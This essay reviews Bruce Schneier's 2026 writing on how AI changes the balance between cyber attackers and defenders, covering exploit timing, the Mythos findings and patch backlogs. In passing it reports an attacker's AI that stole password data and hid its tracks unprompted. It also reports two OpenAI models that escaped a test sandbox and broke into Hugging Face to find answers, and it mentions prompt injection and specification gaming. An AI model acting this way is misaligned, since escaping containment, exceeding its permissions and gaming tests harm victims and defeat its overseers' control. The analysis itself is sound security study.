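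Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches Verizon analyzed, up from 44% a year earlier, though a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more ransomware attacks. 69% of victims refused to pay, and the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875. In the model, refusals and smaller ransoms lower *pV*, which makes cheap attacks more important to criminals.

The confirmed cases from 2026 suggest that the cost per target is also falling. Check Point Research described Bissa Scanner, an AI-assisted operation uncovered in April. Its operators scanned millions of web addresses for one known vulnerability and broke into more than 900 systems without needing a new exploit. They succeeded against fewer than one in a thousand addresses, a rate that is worthwhile only when each attempt costs almost nothing.

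In another of Check Point's cases, an attacker's AI model gained full control of a server holding civil records. Without specific instructions, it then copied password data and hid its tracks. Heelan had been unsure AI could handle these steps inside a victim's network. This is a single success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

Incident responders disagree about how much AI helps the less skilled newcomers Notch described. Cisco Talos found that some attackers got poor results from AI and could barely maintain what they had built, while for sophisticated attackers it was "a true force multiplier". In contrast, ReliaQuest's *How AI Is Used in Practice* reports that AI let less capable attackers use techniques that had been beyond them. Both findings could be true if AI helps amateurs but helps experts more, as Hacktron also guessed.

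In November, Schneier (2026) used *Tracking Incidents of Hacking Using AI Tools* to direct readers to a list of AI-assisted hacking incidents that Daniel Miessler keeps. Readers can use such a list to learn what attackers do with AI, but not to determine what share of attacks involve it, because victims often can't tell.

### The Zero Day Clock

The website Zero Day Clock tracks time to exploit, which is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Schneier, Adkins and Evron signed the site's call to action. The median time to exploit was 771 days for vulnerabilities from 2018 and 84 days for those from 2021, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The average for 2026, excluding extreme values, was minus 23 hours, according to the security company StackHawk. A negative number means that attacks came before disclosure.

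Attackers do not exploit the typical vulnerability before anyone announces it. The Clock includes only vulnerabilities that someone has confirmed in a real attack, about 3,500 of the 235,000 published since 2018, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*. The other 98.5% have no time-to-exploit figure.

The Clock's makers acknowledge that their data also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it is. Suppose that attackers always start using half of their vulnerabilities within a week of disclosure and the other half two years after it. By the end of 2026, the records for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2018 would include both halves, with an average delay of about a year. Only the fast half would appear in the records for 2026, so the average delay would appear to have fallen to less than a week without any change in how attackers behave.

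The early figures have the opposite problem. Jericho (2026) noted in *Zero Day Clock* that few organizations recorded exploitation systematically in 2018, so the first recorded attack may have come long after the first real one. Mandiant's figure for 2018 and 2019 was just 63 days, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026).

Sources also disagree about how often attacks precede disclosure. Jericho found that the Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. The Clock lists 68% of its 2026 vulnerabilities as exploited on or before the day of disclosure. VulnCheck, which supplies most of the Clock's dates, put the figure for the first half of the year at 23.43%, according to the vendor Penligent. The Clock counts from the day a US government database publishes the vulnerability, which can be later than the real disclosure, so some ordinary attacks look like zero-days.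 Jericho has a competing product to sell, but VulnCheck's much lower number supports the criticism.

The downward trend is probably real, since Mandiant's numbers also fell, from 63 days to 5 in 2023 and about minus 7 in 2025. But most of the drop came by 2023, before AI agents could reliably write exploits, so AI can't be the main cause.

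## April to December 2026: Schneier expects dangerous years, then an advantage for defense

Schneier tried to predict whether attackers or defenders would eventually have the advantage, while other practitioners argued about what attackers were already doing. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, which CSO published on April 2, 2026, he described a future of "instant software", which people ask an AI to write when they need it and perhaps delete afterwards. He called his view optimistic and named five unknowns that could decide the outcome.

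### Five unknowns

1. How well can AI find flaws in commercial programs without their source code, the text that programmers write? Schneier expected that a copy of the finished product would soon be enough. That would help attackers, who would no longer have to concentrate on open-source software.
2. How much better will AI get at writing secure code? Schneier thought the programs AI wrote in April were generally full of vulnerabilities. Reliably clean code would be an "enormous advantage" for defenders.
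3. How quickly can AI produce patches that work, and how quickly will customers install them? Speed favors defenders, and delay leaves attackers a window. Schneier was less confident about patching than about finding, because a patch takes more testing and a broader understanding of the program.
4. How plentiful are vulnerabilities, how easy are they to find, and how well do attackers coordinate? Schneier didn't assign this one to a side. A small supply of findable flaws should favor defenders, who can use it up, while a large supply of subtle ones should favor attackers.
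5. Can attackers manipulate the defenders' AI? One method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Schneier wasn't sure anyone would ever solve this. If nobody does, attackers gain, and a network that repairs itself could become another way in.

Schneier also compared how each side spreads the cost of finding a flaw. An attacker who finds one in a popular product can use it on every customer. Suppose the search costs $50,000 and 500 companies run the product. The attacker pays $100 per target. If each company does its own search, they pay $25 million in total, but if they share one search, each company also pays $100. Schneier's optimistic scenario depends on this kind of sharing. He imagined a market in which everyone in a network pays whoever finds and fixes a flaw, though he admitted this might be a stretch.

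Instant software reduces the attacker's return on investment. If only one company runs a program, the attacker spends the whole $50,000 on one target and probably doesn't have a copy to study. Schneier counted this diversity as an advantage for defenders. But defenders also lose the savings that come from sharing a program, and programs that a few AI models assemble from the same libraries may be less diverse than they look.

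Schneier expected that if software became hard to break, attackers would target its users instead, through deception and stolen passwords. Hutchins would say that most attackers already do this.

### The response to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five days after the essay came out. Schneier's first response, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, followed about a week later. He thought giving the largest software vendors early access so that they could patch first was sensible, but he compared Anthropic's evidence to a highlight reel. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time, but Anthropic hadn't said how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. If a tool produced thousands of false alarms, experts would still have to sort through them, so much of the old skill barrier would remain.

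Anthropic has since given a partial answer. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2% as real, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). That figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also gives priority to findings that look serious, so the rest may be less reliable. Claude's severity ratings are a bigger problem. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

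Schneier also doubted that Mythos was special, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. By June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. That claim goes too far, because anyone who reproduces a published example already knows there is a flaw to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the program that gave selected organizations access to Mythos, also says that Mozilla found over ten times more flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos than in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The versions differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap is large. Schneier had a better argument in May, when he noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, as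 comparable to Mythos.

Schneier's most useful response came in late April, in an IEEE Spectrum essay with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. They sorted systems by whether their owners can patch them and whether reported flaws are easy to verify, and they did not expect AI hacking to create a "permanent asymmetry" between offense and defense.

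A tester can run a suspected browser exploit against a private copy to see whether it works, and the browser's maker can then send every user a fix. The operator of a large cloud platform can also change its software quickly, but thousands of services interact there, so a tester may be unable to reproduce a flaw or tell it from a false alarm. Schneier and Raghavan recommended giving each component only the access it needs, which limits the damage from unconfirmed flaws. An engineer can confirm a flaw in an industrial controller fairly easily, but a patch may never arrive, so Schneier and Raghavan would put the controller behind a restrictive firewall and keep the firewall up to date.

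This works better for particular installations than for whole categories of software. Chrome is easy to patch, but the copy inside Discord that Hacktron attacked was nine major versions old.

Schneier and Raghavan thought the advantage would go to defense "eventually, probably", especially where patching and verification are easy. They warned that there might be a few years of constant hacks first.

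### Do defenders find the flaws that attackers would use?

In the April 2 essay, Schneier wrote that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it so that attackers can never use it. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, published in the Guardian on May 8, he gave the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them all.

Those 271 flaws are gone from every updated copy of Firefox. But fixing them hurts attackers only if attackers would have found some of them. Attackers keep their advantage against anyone who doesn't install the patches, and they can regain it elsewhere if new code adds flaws faster than defenders remove old ones.

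Schneier had studied vulnerability rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports among 2,679 vulnerabilities, mostly serious ones, in four widely used pieces of software. They found duplicates for 12.7% of the vulnerabilities. The rate was 21.9% in Android, 14% in Firefox, 10.8% in Chrome and 3.5% in the encryption library OpenSSL. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

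Those are the corrected figures. When the first version came out, the blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) checked its 468 Chrome records with duplicates and found that Google's automatic testing system had generated most of them. The blog put the true rate at about 1.3%. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the mistake and conceded that they shouldn't have applied their rates to the US National Security Agency's secret stock of flaws. They then went through the Chrome records by hand. The revised count still includes cases where Google's automatic system and an outsider found the same flaw. Including them is reasonable here because Schneier's argument depends on defenders' machines finding the flaws that outsiders find.

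A RAND study from the same year came closer to measuring how many secret flaws attackers lose when others find them. It used a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.8% of the underlying flaws within a year. According to CyberSecPolitics, a figure around 5% matched researchers' experience and 20% did not. At RAND's rate, an attacker with 100 secret flaws would still have about 94 a year later. Herr and colleagues thought their own rates were probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public.

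AI seems to have increased the overlap. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that its security list used to get two or three reports a week and now got five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said the list now got duplicates every day, which had never happened before (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). According to Slashdot, the kernel's documentation notes that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people report "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing project, more than once.

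If defenders found a third of an attacker's 100 flaws, the attacker would be left with 67. Patching would then remove a much larger share of the attacker's flaws than in 2017, but a third is a generous estimate, because these duplicates come from people who report what they find, often using the same tools. An attacker with different tools or expert knowledge of, say, medical devices will find different flaws. Defenders will also remove the easy flaws first, which leaves attackers with the ones that nobody else is likely to find.

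More overlap also makes slow patching more dangerous. If several researchers can find a flaw on the same day, an attacker may find it that day too. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, concluded that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware). Bagnall added that AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone patches at once.

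### Can patching keep up?

Maintainers are patching flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reports them, according to the company's figures. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the backlog is clearing. As of November 2, Anthropic's models had also produced 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which nobody had reviewed.

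Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that there was "something fishy about the data". Garrity also found inconsistencies. Nearly five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some later totals fell because many reported findings duplicated other Anthropic findings. Still, Anthropic's main explanations in May for the low number of patches were fairly ordinary: maintainers were overloaded, many flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

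Organizations that maintain their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws, and business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security to patch over 2,100 in the tool's first three weeks. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who have no extra time to handle the additional work that better flaw-finding creates.

Installing patches in a hurry has its own risks. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The experts it cited thought emergency patches were now a major cause of some outages. Forlini (2026) also reported in *A failure of implementation* that some patches for flaws found by AI were causing system failures.

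In *Don't Blame Cyberattacks for Recent Outages*, published on November 20, Schneier, by contrast, called the November outages unrelated coincidences that did not seem to result from AI, and said economic incentives had made infrastructure fragile. But he had written in April that large organizations delay updates because an untested one might break their systems. If the experts are right about even some of the outages, that caution is justified, and attackers will have longer to exploit unpatched flaws.

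New code is the other difficulty. Suppose AI lets a company release ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line. The company would have to catch 90% of those flaws before release to keep the number reaching customers from rising. Schneier expects better models to write safer code, but he pointed out in July that newer models will attack software that older models wrote. Code that passes every test on release can therefore become easy to break a year later.

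On November 2, in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), Schneier repeated a claim that 3% of all critical bugs ever recorded had been found in the previous month. Even if that's right, we can't tell from it whether old code is getting cleaner or new code is getting worse.

### Ability without skill

The Guardian published Schneier's essay on the loss of the skill barrier on June 29, and he reprinted it on his blog in July as *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and their skill made the claim at least partly believable. Later, "script kiddies" did damage with tools they hadn't written and didn't understand. Schneier argued that AI is rapidly widening this gap between what people know and what they can do.

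Schneier worried about attackers' restraint as well as their numbers. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, he wrote, but murderous doctors are rare because long training also instills a moral code. The comparison is imperfect, since medical school also screens out impulsive people and gives its graduates a career to lose, and plenty of skilled hackers became criminals anyway. But AI lets people skip the training, so Schneier's concern holds whichever part of it prevents harm. His concern depends more on how many people want to break into computers and have lacked only the skill. If Hutchins is right about how easily criminals get passwords, that number may be smaller than Schneier feared.

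Schneier did not think safeguards on commercial models would help for long. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests or report the people who make them, but it can't control an open-weight model on someone else's computer. He thought reporting might help for "a few months at best". He also did not think developers could remove the dangerous knowledge from models, because defenders need the same knowledge to find and fix flaws.

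In a July 30 essay for Foreign Policy, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier gave the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had just released. He wrote that it rivals its US competitors in performance, and that any technical lead American companies have is now only a few months. But overall performance is only indirect evidence of how well Kimi K3 can hack.

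A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so a software maker with enough staff could fix many flaws before attackers got a similar model. The delay only postpones the problem for controllers that nobody can patch.

### Schneier turns to defense

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were taking a hacking test and apparently went looking for the answers. Schneier wrote his Foreign Policy essay in response to the break-in. He called all attempts at control futile, including restricted releases, export controls and pauses in research, and said policy should turn to defense. He wanted the US government to make clear that it would not ban models with advanced cyber abilities.

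Schneier's best evidence was Hugging Face's experience. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions kept it from using their leading models to analyze the attack, so it turned to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. This strongly supports giving defenders access, but it's a weaker argument against all control, because a company can restrict the public and still admit defenders it has checked, as Anthropic was already doing with its Cyber Verification Program. Delaying public access can also help if defenders use the time to patch, and in April Schneier himself had approved of letting vendors patch first.

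On August 7, in a keynote at DEF CON, Schneier warned about AI that hacks without being told to. He called this the genie problem, because people never spell out every condition when they ask for something. In one soccer simulation, an AI learned to kick the ball out of bounds so that the opposing goalkeeper had to throw it in and leave the goal undefended. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI told to maximize performance and pass the tests might invent the same trick without anyone intending to cheat. The break-in at Hugging Face was a similar case. Attacker economics can't explain such incidents, because no attacker decided that the break-in was worth the effort.

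### Structural but not permanent

In April, Schneier contributed to Evron's briefing, which called the attackers' gain structural, and wrote with Raghavan that there would be no permanent asymmetry. Both claims can be true if the gain comes from slow patching, which could last for years and still end. In May, he similarly wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them, but that defenders would eventually have the advantage. For software that its makers can update, the two April claims therefore differ mainly in the period they cover.

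The difference is real for equipment that nobody can patch, because the owner can only isolate or replace it. Schneier and Raghavan didn't estimate how long such equipment would stay in use.

The transition could also take longer than a few years. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Better models alone won't change that if the obstacles lie in defenders' organizations.

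The constant hacks that Schneier and Raghavan feared hadn't clearly arrived by then. Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities (CyberScoop, 2026). The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack did fall, from 120 days to 80 (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). But these figures cover only disclosed flaws, so they leave out any that attackers have found with AI and kept secret.
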